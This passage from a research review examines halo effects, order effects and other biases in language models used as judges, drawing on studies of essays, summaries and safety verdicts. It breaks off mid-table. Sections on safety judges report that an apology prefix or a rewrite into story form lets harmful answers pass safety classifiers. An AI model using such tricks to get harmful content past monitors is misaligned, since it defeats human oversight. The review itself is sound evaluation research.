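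Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, report much higher figures. Across four models, three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays, the scores for individual traits explained between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variance in the overall scores. But they doubt that the judges build the overall score from its parts. The order of importance they inferred for the judges' traits hardly resembled that for human raters, with rank correlations between −.07 and .20. They found that the structure the rubric imposed explained 17 times as much of the variation in this behavior as the choice of model did. That may account for much of the difference from Arena-Hard Auto, where the rubric required judges to change their weights from question to question.

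A halo effect also can't be detected from how much of a judge's overall score its trait scores explain. In the previous section's worked example, the judge's overall impression is half the sum of its honesty and helpfulness scores, so those scores explain 100% of it. A perfect judge's two scores would also explain 100% of its overall score if that score were their sum.

The mismatch with human priorities is more interesting, but correlated scores make such weights hard to estimate. If a judge's scores for two traits correlate at .95, the sampling variance of each weight is about ten times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. The judges may therefore rank the traits differently from humans partly by chance.

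### Residual halo in essay scores

A better approach is to remove the part of each score that an essay's quality can explain and check whether the remainders correlate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026) does this, following a plan registered before data collection. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese essays that students wrote as practice for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on five competencies, from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. It gave all five scores in one call each time, with too little room to write out its reasoning first.

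The calculation starts with a many-facet Rasch model, which treats each score as the outcome of several influences:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − repetition effect − step difficulty

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that the judge gives score category *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gives the category below. The fitted model predicts the score each judge will give each essay on each competency. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, divided by the expected spread. If the model predicts 120 for an essay on two competencies and the judge gives 160 on both, both residuals are positive. When a judge's residuals for two competencies tend to be positive together and negative together across essays, they correlate positively. The five competencies make ten pairs, and the judge's residual halo is the average of the ten correlations.

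Residual halo averaged .264 over the twelve judges. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest value, .15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, .49. Newer versions were not consistently better. Residual halo fell from .38 to .16 between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, but rose from .25 to .49 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite, and from .15 to .20 between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

Residual halo can miss part of a halo effect because the model estimates each essay's quality from all the raters together. An impression that every rater shares therefore becomes part of the quality estimate, as it does in Ito and Kashima's model of crowd ratings.

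Residual halo can also overstate the error. If one judge correctly scores an essay higher than the other judges do on every competency, its residuals are all positive, so its more accurate scores count as halo. Residual halo measures how far a judge's disagreements with the panel apply to the whole essay rather than to particular competencies.

### A comparison with human raters that reversed

The registered plan was to compare the judges with trained human raters. The Portuguese essays could not be used for this because there was no record of who gave their human scores. The audit instead took its human baseline from sets 7 and 8 of ASAP, a public collection of English school essays, in which two trained raters had scored several traits of each essay. The raters' residual halo was between .00 and .07 on set 7 and .26 on set 8, and the pooled baseline was .148.

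The judges' mean of .264 was higher than this by .116, just over the registered margin of .10. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays on one rubric and the people English essays on others. The baseline also averaged two very different groups, and the plan had not specified exactly what would count as passing. After an independent reviewer objected to the difference in rubrics, the author had eleven judges score the traits of the English essays too, and fitted one model per set to the judges and the human raters together. The result reversed:

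| Essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 | .07–.36 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .27–.58 | .53 and .59 |

No judge had more residual halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. On set 8, two judges, Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B, had levels between those of the two human raters.

The author nevertheless calls the question unresolved and asks for a registered replication in which people and judges use the same rubric. The second comparison was exploratory, and the author requested it after seeing which way the first had come out. The author admits that a clear result in the judges' favor might not have prompted a further check. Another problem is that the residual halo depends on which raters are in the statistical model. The same human scores had a residual halo of .00 to .26 when the model contained only people and .36 to .59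 when it also contained the judges.

A simplified version of the calculation suggests why. Suppose a rater's score on each of four traits is the sum of the essay's quality, the rater's personal opinion of the whole essay, and noise specific to the trait, where the opinion and the noise have equal variance. If only two raters score the essay, the estimate of its quality is the average of their scores. That average includes half of each rater's personal opinion, and the residual halo is .27. With thirteen raters, as in the second comparison, the estimate includes very little of any one opinion, and the residual halo rises to .47 even though the rater scores the same way.

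The effect on the human raters may have been larger still, because eleven of the thirteen raters were language models. When the two people agreed about an essay and the judges as a group disagreed with them, the estimate of quality would have been closer to the judges' scores. The opinion the people shared would have shown up as residual halo in both people's scores.

If this is right, the first comparison was unfair to the judges because it measured them within a large panel and the people within a panel of two. The second compared people with a consensus made up mostly of language models, which put the people at a disadvantage. The audit is good evidence that judges' scores contain a shared impression, but it doesn't show whether that impression is stronger in their scores or in people's. A fairer test would estimate each essay's quality from raters outside the comparison.

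### Experts, crowd workers and two judges of summaries

A comparison between model judges and human raters depends as much on the choice of people as on the choice of model. The standard dataset for this comparison, *SummEval* (2020), contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers tended to give similar ratings on all four criteria even where the experts saw differences, and the average ratings of the two groups were almost uncorrelated.

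Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two judges score the same summaries, with a separate prompt for each criterion. The judges were Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. To see how far a source separates two criteria, Haldar and colleagues treated its two sets of scores as if they came from two raters and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. Here 1 means that the source gave identical scores on both criteria, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Averaged over the six pairs of criteria, the results were:

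| Source | Mean alpha | Mean alpha, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | .05 | .27 |
| Crowd workers | .45 | .45 |
| Gemma 3 | .10 | .34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | .06 | .21 |

By this measure, both judges separated the criteria about as well as the experts did and far better than the crowd workers, but they grouped the criteria differently from the experts. The experts' scores formed two pairs, coherence with relevance (.52) and consistency with fluency (.43), and the values between the pairs were slightly negative. Gemma 3's strongest pair was coherence and fluency (.53), and its alpha for consistency and fluency was −.42. Qwen 3.5's consistency scores stood apart from its scores for the other three criteria, which were weakly linked to one another.

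Krippendorff's alpha can understate a halo effect because it counts a difference in level between criteria as disagreement. Suppose a judge gives half of the summaries 5 for consistency and the rest 4, and always scores fluency exactly two points lower. The correlation between the criteria is 1, and the fluency scores add no information. Yet alpha is −.6, which makes it look as if the judge separates the two criteria sharply.

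Something like this seems to have happened with fluency. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 gave the same rating as the experts on only 13% of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%. When they differed from the experts, they usually scored lower, though both gave high scores for consistency. Gemma 3's alpha with the experts on fluency was −.38, although its unrounded scores had a rank correlation of .25 with theirs. The crowd workers' most common rating was 4 on every criterion, which would raise their alpha between criteria even if they ranked the summaries differently on each. Some of the gap between the judges and the crowd therefore probably comes from where each source puts its scores on the scale. Ordinary correlations between the criteria would show how much.

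Haldar and colleagues also examined the judges' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which break it down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out the features that tracked the experts' ratings on each criterion. Two sets of features picked out for the same criterion, using different halves of the summaries, overlapped by .86 in Gemma 3 and .83 in Qwen 3.5. Sets for two different criteria overlapped by only .62 in Gemma 3 and .40 in Qwen 3.5.

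This is reasonable evidence that the judges contain information that distinguishes the criteria. It is weaker evidence that they apply the criteria separately, because the features were selected using the experts' ratings, which differ between criteria whatever the judge does. The judges also seem to contain information that their scores don't reflect. In seven of eight cases, simple classifiers trained on these features predicted the expert ratings better than the judge's own score did. A halo in the scores might therefore arise late, when the judge converts this information into a number.

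How well a judge agrees with humans can depend on which humans provide the ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one judge's scores for the *SummEval* summaries correlated at .43 to .61 with the experts' scores but only .03 to .07 with the crowd workers'. A judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The crowd workers' average ratings were reliable, not just noise, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's did. Claims that judges show less halo than people therefore need to specify the human group, since the crowd workers' mean alpha on these summaries was nine times the experts'.

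### Testing the scores where the criteria diverge

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, offer a statistic that is less likely to mislead than a correlation between criteria. They reason that a judge influenced by other criteria will make its worst mistakes on texts that are good on the criterion being scored but bad on the others, or the reverse. For example, a dull but accurate summary is a good test of whether a judge can score accuracy alone, which a summary that is good on every criterion can't show.

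The CorrGap measure takes one criterion at a time as the target. For each text, it calculates how far the human score on the target is from the average human score on the other criteria, using percentiles so that the scales match. It then splits each set of texts with the same human target score in half by the size of this difference. This gives two groups with nearly the same distribution of target scores, one in which the criteria diverge and one in which they mostly agree. CorrGap is the difference between the two groups in how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the human scores. A judge whose scores don't depend on the other criteria should have a CorrGap of about 0.

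Li and Chaturvedi first tested CorrGap on FactScore, which should have almost no halo effect. FactScore breaks a summary into single facts and checks each one against the article, so a summary's fluent prose can hardly raise its score. FactScore's gap was between .05 and .06 and was not statistically significant. When the same three language models judged consistency in the usual way, by writing an analysis and then a score, their gaps were between .12 and .22, all significant.

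They then tested ten judges on four datasets of summaries, conversations and stories. Every judge had a significant gap on at least some criteria, and wherever a gap was significant, the judge did worse on the texts whose criteria diverged. GPT-5.4-mini was the best judge overall, but its average gap was .15, and on *SummEval* its gap was significant for all four criteria. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their gaps were not consistently smaller.

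Errors by the human raters could also produce a gap, since a mistaken score is more likely to differ from the other scores for the same text. Li and Chaturvedi found that the raters agreed with one another about equally well in both groups, which makes random error an unlikely explanation. Comparing agreement would not reveal a halo that all the raters shared.

One of the ten judges was Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, which separated the criteria well in the study by Haldar and colleagues. Both studies used the *SummEval* summaries, separate prompts and a similar scoring method. Yet Gemma 3's average gap was .25, again significant for all four criteria. Gemma 3 does give different scores on different criteria, but those scores are noticeably less accurate when the criteria diverge. CorrGap is the better guide to whether the judge confuses the criteria because it uses human scores as an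 outside measure.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measure how many independent dimensions a judge's scores use by counting the principal components (uncorrelated combinations of the scores) needed to reproduce 95% of the variance. Fourteen judges scored 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The human scores needed all four components, while the scores from eleven of the judges needed three or fewer.

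If the four scores vary equally and all correlate equally, the number of dimensions drops to three only once the correlation reaches .8, so the result could indicate a strong halo. But it could also come from judges using a narrow range of scores. If a judge gives almost every answer the same clarity score, its number of dimensions will also drop to three, even if its other scores are independent. The median judge's scores had less than half the spread of the human raters' scores. The number of dimensions hardly predicted how well a judge agreed with people (*r* = .12). A dimension can reflect noise or something that people don't care about.

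### What explains the disagreement

The four main results differ in more than their judges:

| Study | Scoring | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feuer and colleagues | Joint | Rank correlation, probably over models | Above .93 for most pairs |
| *LLM Judges as Raters* | Joint | Correlation of residuals over essays | .15 to .49 |
| Haldar and colleagues | Separate | Krippendorff's alpha over summaries | Means of .06 and .10 |
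| Li and Chaturvedi | Mostly separate | Loss of accuracy where criteria diverge | Average gaps of .12 to .22 |

The choice of statistic probably matters most. Two statistics computed on the same summaries give very different results for Gemma 3, and the human essay raters' residual halo rose sharply although their scores did not change. The unit of analysis also matters. Even the raw correlations in the essay audit, which were computed over single essays, reached only .79, so part of the drop from .93 is not due to better judges or the Rasch model.

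Joint scoring explains some of the rest. Scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved residual halo in a small test within the essay audit. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored the *SummEval* criteria jointly, and its coherence score influenced its consistency score enough to make the consistency score less accurate. But Li and Chaturvedi found gaps even with separate prompts, so joint scoring can't be the whole cause.

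The evidence that newer judges have less of a halo effect is weak. The oldest judges have the highest correlations, but theirs are also the only scores that researchers averaged over hundreds of questions. In the essay audit, where everything else stayed the same, some updates reduced residual halo and others increased it. The table includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures may not apply to those models.

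The tasks also differ greatly from alignment evaluation. Essays and news summaries rarely contain anything as striking as a threat or a lie, and only one criterion in the table, safety on Arena-Hard Auto, concerns whether a model behaves well. If alarming content causes the strongest halo effects, these studies would underestimate them.

A researcher who compares ten fine-tuned variants of a model on average scores for honesty and harmlessness has, much like Feuer and colleagues, few models and little noise left after averaging. Correlations across single transcripts within each variant would be more useful, because differences between variants can't produce them. They would still combine real links between the traits with links the judge introduces.

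Even being able to predict a judge's overall score from its trait scores does little to explain what affects either. When Bhat and Varma deliberately made one trait of a text worse, judges with highly predictable overall scores did not necessarily respond to the change.

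## Experiments that change one property of a text and watch the other scores

An experiment can show whether the judge created a correlation between two scores, which the correlation alone can't show. The researcher changes one property of a text, then has the judge score both versions on every criterion. The score for the edited property should change. Any change in the other scores is spillover, and if the edit left the other properties unchanged, the judge must have produced it. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same logic when they changed the filmed instructor's manner and kept his face and accent.

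For a criterion that the edit should not affect,

spillover = average score of the originals − average score of the edited copies

A spillover figure is hard to interpret without two other measurements. The first is how often the judge changes its verdict when it rereads an identical text. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, repeats some calls on unedited items to measure this noise. The second is whether the judge detects the edit at all, since a judge that gives every text a 3 has no spillover. Chen and colleagues formalize this as two requirements, that a judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the property it is scoring and change it when a minimal edit changes that property. They prove that meeting one requirement does not imply meeting the other.

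### Eighteen edits and eleven criteria

The most thorough experiment of this kind comes from an early paper, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024). It began with the observation that GPT-3.5's scores for one quality of a summary sometimes agreed better with human scores for a different quality than for the same one. To find out why, the researchers collected definitions from about 300 papers and arranged 11 common criteria in a tree. Fluency, for example, includes grammaticality, and faithfulness to the source includes both non-contradiction and non-hallucination (adding nothing that can't be confirmed from the source). An edit that damages one criterion should lower the score for that criterion and for any broader one that includes it, but no others.

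They then designed 18 kinds of edit and applied each to 1,000 short texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables). Four of the edits followed simple rules, such as swapping words or deleting a sentence, and GPT-4 produced the other 14 from handwritten examples. In one summary, Josh wants a tablet, and Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung would be cheaper. The "conflicting fact" edit has Brian say that Apple is the best brand and that Josh should avoid Samsung. The edited summary is wrong about the conversation, but its English is as good as before.

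The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a smaller model that its developers had trained specifically for judging. Each judge saw one criterion per call, wrote a short analysis and gave a score from 1 to 5, and Hu and colleagues averaged ten such scores. These are some of the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores:

| Edit | Targeted criterion | Fluency | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Overall quality |
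|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting fact | 3.68 (non-contradiction) | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.09 |
| Different entity | 2.91 (non-contradiction) | 1.97 | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.58 | 2.20 |
| Spelling mistake | 3.65 (grammaticality) | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| Unsupported detail added | 2.17 (non-hallucination) | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.11 (informativeness) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

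The conflicting fact lowered non-contradiction by 3.68 points out of a possible 4, but it also lowered fluency by 2.80 and grammaticality by 2.78. The drop in grammaticality is the most striking, because the definition in the prompt required the judge to assess grammar "regardless of its content and meaning". The judge scored each criterion in a separate call, so earlier scores can't have caused this spillover. Its written analysis may have contributed, because Hu and colleagues found cases where GPT-3.5's analysis covered other criteria.

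The last row shows why researchers must check that the judge noticed the edit. Deleting a sentence hardly changed the scores for unrelated criteria, but it hardly changed the informativeness score either, so the lack of spillover is not evidence of good judgment.

The unedited texts scored around 5 on every criterion, which left almost no room for a score to rise, so the experiment measures only the horn effect.

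### What kind of halo this is

The drops also help to distinguish between the explanations of halo that psychologists proposed for human raters. Confusion between similar criteria is unlikely, because grammar has little in common with factual agreement with a source. The salient-trait account fits better, since contradictions affected every score. But spelling mistakes also lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22, which that account does not predict.

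Both results are consistent with a general impression that weights contradictions heavily. In the table, spillover follows the drop in overall quality more closely than the drop in the targeted criterion. Adding an unsupported detail lowered non-hallucination by 2.17 but overall quality by only 0.39 and grammaticality by 0.41. Spelling mistakes and conflicting facts lowered their own criteria by almost the same amount, but conflicting facts lowered overall quality and the other criteria far more. This is only a pattern in the averages, and Hu and colleagues did not test it.

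A halo effect would help explain an unexpected result. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the others unchanged, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus did worst at both and barely distinguished the criteria. GPT-4's overall scores also reacted more strongly than GPT-3.5's. Inserting a negation that contradicted the source lowered GPT-4's overall score by 1.93 and GPT-3.5's by 0.31. If a judge's other scores follow its general impression, a judge that notices more errors will also lower the unrelated scores more. A more capable judge could then have a larger halo effect, at least until it learns to score the criteria separately.

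Hu and colleagues also removed the criterion's definition, its name, or both. The edits still lowered scores by similar amounts when the criterion was empty or just the word "Aspect". The judges seem to have had a default way of assessing a text that the stated criterion only partly changed. Giving the judges more detailed definitions or telling them to consider only the given criterion made little difference.

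*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the text fixed and changed the criterion instead. It used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, with answers by Gemma and Llama models. Another model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite. A judge that followed the criterion would always reverse its verdict, but this one did so for only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's answers and 32.2% of those with Llama's. Because Mistral-7B is a small model, some of its reversed criteria may not be true opposites, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. The low rates still suggest that the judge relied heavily on an impression that did not depend on the criterion.

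Two studies look for this impression inside the judge. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) used 25 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, to score essays. For each scoring rubric, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that represented it, then pushed the activity along that direction. The directions were partly separate, yet pushing along another rubric's direction changed the score almost as much as pushing along the right one, as if all the rubrics fed into one shared control. In the seven models that agreed best with human scores, the right direction changed the score by only 0.011 points more, or 1.9% of its effect.

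*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) traced how two small judges react to eight kinds of error in a summary. Different errors produced different early patterns of activity, which then converged on a shared pathway, and the rating formed late, around layer 25 or 26 of 32. The judges rated wrong names and reversed meanings most harshly and wrong verb tenses most mildly. The study did not measure spillover, but a shared pathway is consistent with the earlier suggestion from Haldar and colleagues' work that a halo arises when the judge turns separate information into a number. Neither study used judges like those in current alignment evaluations, so this is only a plausible mechanism.

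### An apology and an offer of help

Judges of safety also react to edits that should make no difference. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families on 2,303 pairs of answers to dangerous or sensitive requests. They tried five "artifacts", meaning features that should not affect how safe an answer is:

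- An apology at the start, which says that the chatbot can't respond. The full harmful answer still follows.
- A fake authoritative source.
- A closing offer to help with anything else, which they call the halo artifact.
- A longer rewording with the same meaning.
- A change in which answer the judge reads first.

In the first of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's two tests, the judge compares an answer with a copy that contains the artifact, and the correct verdict is a tie. The net preference is the share of comparisons that the altered copy wins minus the share that it loses. In the second test, which is closer to ordinary use, the judge compares answers by two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant add the artifact to all of one model's answers and measure how much that model's win rate changes. They swap the order of the answers to study the position effect and average over both orders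 for the other artifacts.

| Judge | Apology, copy test | Closing offer, copy test | Apology, win-rate shift | Closing offer, win-rate shift | Position, win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −14 | 15 | 0 | −4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 10 | 1 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | −17 | 4 | −1 | −16 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
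| Command R | −49 | −4 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

For position, a positive number means that the judge favored the first answer.

Nine of the 11 judges preferred the copy with an apology, with net preferences from 39% to 97% for GPT-4 Turbo (98% in the paper's abstract). An apology before ten tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory does not make the tweets safer. The effect was much smaller, at no more than 15 points, when the two answers differed in substance. Comparing near-identical texts exaggerates a small preference because the judge has no other difference to consider. The 97% therefore shows the consistency of GPT-4 Turbo's preference rather than its strength.

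Position had the opposite pattern. Nine judges showed little position effect when the two answers were nearly the same, probably because they detected the tie. When the answers came from two different models, their order changed win rates by up to 29 points, more than any other artifact did.

The closing offer of help changed win rates by at most 2 points in the realistic test. In the copy test, net preferences ranged from −17% to 10%. If a friendly tone created a good impression that spread to safety, this edit should have raised the scores, so the result is mild evidence against that halo. However, one polite sentence may be too weak to change the impression of a whole answer, and the judges may have seen such offers too often to be influenced by them.

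The apology result probably isn't a halo effect either. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that models usually apologize when they refuse an unsafe request, so apologies and safe answers occur together in the data that judges learn from. A judge could learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. That would be an error in scoring one trait, and a halo effect involves at least two. Their judges compared answers only on safety, so the experiment could not have detected an effect on honesty or helpfulness scores.

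A learned cue can still produce a spurious correlation between traits if the judge uses the same cue for both. Suppose a judge treats apologies as a sign of both safety and honesty. Model variants that apologize more will score higher on both traits, even if they are no safer or more honest. To test whether the judge is relying on a cue or a general impression, a researcher could add an apology to a text and also have the judge score a trait that apologies don't commonly indicate, such as arithmetical accuracy. A general impression would raise that score too.

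The larger models generally agreed better with human verdicts but were not consistently less sensitive to the artifacts. Combining judges in a jury reduced this sensitivity but did not eliminate it.

### Direct tests of the halo effect

Some experiments are modeled on psychologists' halo tests. Malberg and colleagues included one among their 30 tests of bias in management decisions. In both conditions, the model rates one attribute of a business asset on a 7-point scale, but in one of them the prompt also describes a separate attribute of the asset as very good or very bad. Their usual measure is the change in the rating divided by the larger of the two ratings, and it is positive when the change goes in the direction the bias predicts. A predicted rise from 4 to 6 would count as 0.33.

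The 20 models averaged 0.34, and GPT-4o scored 0.33. Scores ranged from 0.14 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for WizardLM-2 8x22B. A program that answered at random scored −0.02, so the measure itself did not create the effect.

These effects are large, but they are closer to the weak form of halo, in which a judge relies on an impression where it lacks information. Some of these inferences may be reasonable, since someone who knows only that a machine is beautifully made has some reason to expect it to be reliable. The test assumes that the two attributes, which GPT-4o chose, are independent.

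*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) has a similar difficulty. A language model rated a business model, with a line added to say who backed it. The names of the investor Peter Thiel and the entrepreneur Elon Musk raised the ratings by about 13 percentage points compared with an unknown name. The study calls this a halo effect. A successful investor's support is some evidence that a business is good, so the rise is not entirely an error, though fame probably plays a part.

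*Blinded by Context* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) used information with less bearing on the ratings. Models gave invented applicants for three jobs at a technology company ten ratings, which covered education, technical skill, experience and communication. The researchers kept the résumé the same and added a paragraph about a hobby, a social-media-style photograph, or a five-second video.

Hobbies had little effect on most models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered the total of the ten ratings by 4.7 points when the applicant liked baking. Photographs had a larger effect. A rooftop portrait raised the total from LLaVA-OneVision 72B by 5.7 points, although it contained no information about the applicant's qualifications. When given a video, GPT-4o-mini raised its total by about 2 to 2.5 points, depending on whether the background was an office, a café or a home.

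Kim and colleagues count a change in ratings as a halo effect only if a measure of how far the model's written reasons depart from the résumé statistically accounts for the whole change. Many of the changes don't meet this definition, including the 2.6 points that a studio portrait added to GPT-4o-mini's total. The definition seems too strict, because it assumes that a model's reasons reveal what influenced it, and the reasons given by Nisbett and Wilson's students did not. The changes in the ratings are better evidence, since the résumé was identical throughout.

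The effects also varied by criterion. Ratings of education were generally the most stable, probably because the résumé states an applicant's education. Ratings of experience and communication require more interpretation and were affected more by hobbies. The weak form predicts this pattern, and many alignment traits are closer to communication than to education in how much interpretation they require. However, LLaVA-OneVision 72B raised even the education ratings after seeing a photograph, which looks like the strong form.

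### Whether an edit changes only one property

In all these experiments, the edit may also have changed the other properties. For example, a summary that contradicts its source might be harder to follow. If so, a lower coherence score is accurate and isn't evidence of spillover.

To check the expected effects of each edit, Hu and colleagues had forty annotators compare original and edited texts side by side and say which was better on a given criterion. With the most detailed definitions of the criteria, the annotators' majority verdicts matched the expected effects in 94.4% of the combinations of edit and criterion. The researchers counted spillover only where the majority verdict and the expected effect agreed. The annotators did not think that a conflicting fact made a text less fluent or less grammatical.

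This check is good, but it covered only four source texts, each with all 18 edits, while the judges scored a thousand. A majority verdict also hides small effects, because an edit would count as leaving coherence unchanged even if a third of the annotators thought it had made the text slightly less coherent. And people who see two versions side by side can find the exact difference, whereas the judge scored each version alone.

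The objection is strongest for effects such as the 1.10 drop in simplicity after GPT-4 added an unsupported detail. In the example about Josh, the addition says that Brian "has extensive experience in tech gadget reviews", which makes the sentence longer and arguably less simple. The objection is very weak for the effect of a conflicting fact on grammaticality, because a false statement can be grammatical and the definition of grammaticality excluded meaning. Accidental errors by GPT-4 are unlikely to explain an average drop of 2.78, which is larger than the 2.11 that the judge took off for a different entity.

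Collecting new human labels for every edited text gives a stronger check. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) did this for 100 model answers, half of them harmful, after another model rewrote them as bullet points, news or stories. The annotator did not see the original labels but agreed with at least 99% of them in every style. Yet when the answers became stories, the safety judge from the HarmBench benchmark missed 36% of the harmful ones instead of 12%. Another judge, ShieldGemma, went from 50% to 70%, while LLaMA Guard hardly changed. The HarmBench judge's increase was only 12 of the 50 harmful answers, but a change in how harmful the answers were is unlikely to explain it, because the human labels barely changed. This shows that style affected the harmfulness verdicts, but it does not show that one alignment trait affected another.

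It will often be hard to edit a text so that only one alignment trait changes. A false statement about a safe dose of medicine is both dishonest and dangerous, so a judge should lower both scores. The invented expenses example is easier to edit. Removing the remark about people who can't add would make the answer more polite without changing its correction or admission of uncertainty, so the honesty score should stay at 5. None of the experiments above makes this kind of edit and then scores a full set of alignment traits.

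### Evidence on newer judges

No one appears to have published a replication of Hu and colleagues' experiment that uses the leading judges of 2026. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) calls it "criteria entanglement bias" when a judge gives similar scores across dimensions even though some are clearly weaker, but the judges it tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are also old. *LLM Judges as Raters* has recent results, but they come from correlations between residuals, not from editing texts.

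*MAWILE* tests a recent judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, with edited texts. In one comparison, the judge changed its verdict after 6.0% of the edits that preserved meaning and on 2.3% of repeated calls with no edit, so the edits added less than 4 percentage points to its ordinary inconsistency. It lowered its verdict as expected after only 62.9% of the edits that made a text worse, so part of its stability may come from insensitivity to changes. The test does not record whether editing one property changed the score for another.

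The best evidence of confusion between criteria in a newer judge is therefore still Li and Chaturvedi's finding that GPT-5.4-mini became less accurate where the criteria diverged. This finding agrees with Hu and colleagues that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how many points a contradiction would now take off a fluency score. The drop of 2.80 was measured with GPT-3.5, so a researcher using a current judge would have to repeat the experiment to get a figure for that judge.

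## Effects of order: earlier scores, criterion order and answer position

Three kinds of order can affect a judge's verdict. In joint scoring, a score the judge has already written can pull the next one toward it. The position of a criterion or a score level in the rubric can raise or lower a score. When a judge compares two answers, it may favor one because of its position. Not all of these errors make traits look correlated.

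### Which order effects can link two traits

An order effect creates a spurious correlation between two scores only if it shifts both by amounts that vary together from one transcript to the next. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 points to whichever criterion comes first, and honesty always comes first. Every transcript's honesty score is then 0.4 points too high, which raises the average but doesn't change the correlation between honesty and helpfulness.

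The effect of an earlier score is different because it depends on the text. A low honesty score lowers the helpfulness score that follows and a high one raises it, so the two scores are correlated even if the traits are independent.

Answer position can make a judge's verdicts on different traits agree within a single comparison. Suppose a judge compares two models' answers on honesty and then on helpfulness, can't tell which is better on either, and picks the second answer both times. One model has now won on both traits only because of its answer's position. If this happens in a fifth of comparisons, and if the order of the answers is random and the judge's other verdicts on the two traits are independent, the verdicts will correlate at .2. But each model benefits about equally often, so the effect mostly averages out of the models' win rates.

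### Earlier scores in the same reply

The early evidence on joint scoring comes from *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. GPT-4 scored each *SummEval* summary from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at .979, while human scores for the same two traits correlated at .315.

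That gap is large, but it doesn't show how much earlier scores influenced later ones. GPT-4 may have based all four scores on one overall impression of each summary. The human correlation is also low partly because people gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, so those scores varied too little to correlate strongly with the others.

Changing the order in which a judge scores traits gives better evidence of halo effects. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 scored the coherence of the same summaries first, second, third or fourth among the traits. Its agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was .400 when coherence came first, .391 when it came second, .359 when third and .368 when fourth. Because the summaries didn't change, the scores written before coherence probably explain the lower agreement in later positions.

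However, agreement was only 8% lower when coherence was scored fourth instead of first, and it was slightly lower in third place than in fourth. If the earlier scores had largely replaced the judge's own assessment of coherence, agreement should have fallen further, unless those scores were almost as good a guide to coherence. A good part of the correlation in joint scoring therefore probably comes from an impression the judge has before it writes any score. The essay audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* is consistent with this, because scoring traits in separate calls halved residual halo but did not eliminate it.

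### Earlier scores of the same work

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges for a similar effect. The judges scored 20 fixed answers of moderate to good quality, which included summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Scores ran from 0 to 5, and 4 was a pass. In the anchored condition, the prompt also described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random prior score that was always below 4. Of 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271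 produced usable scores.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
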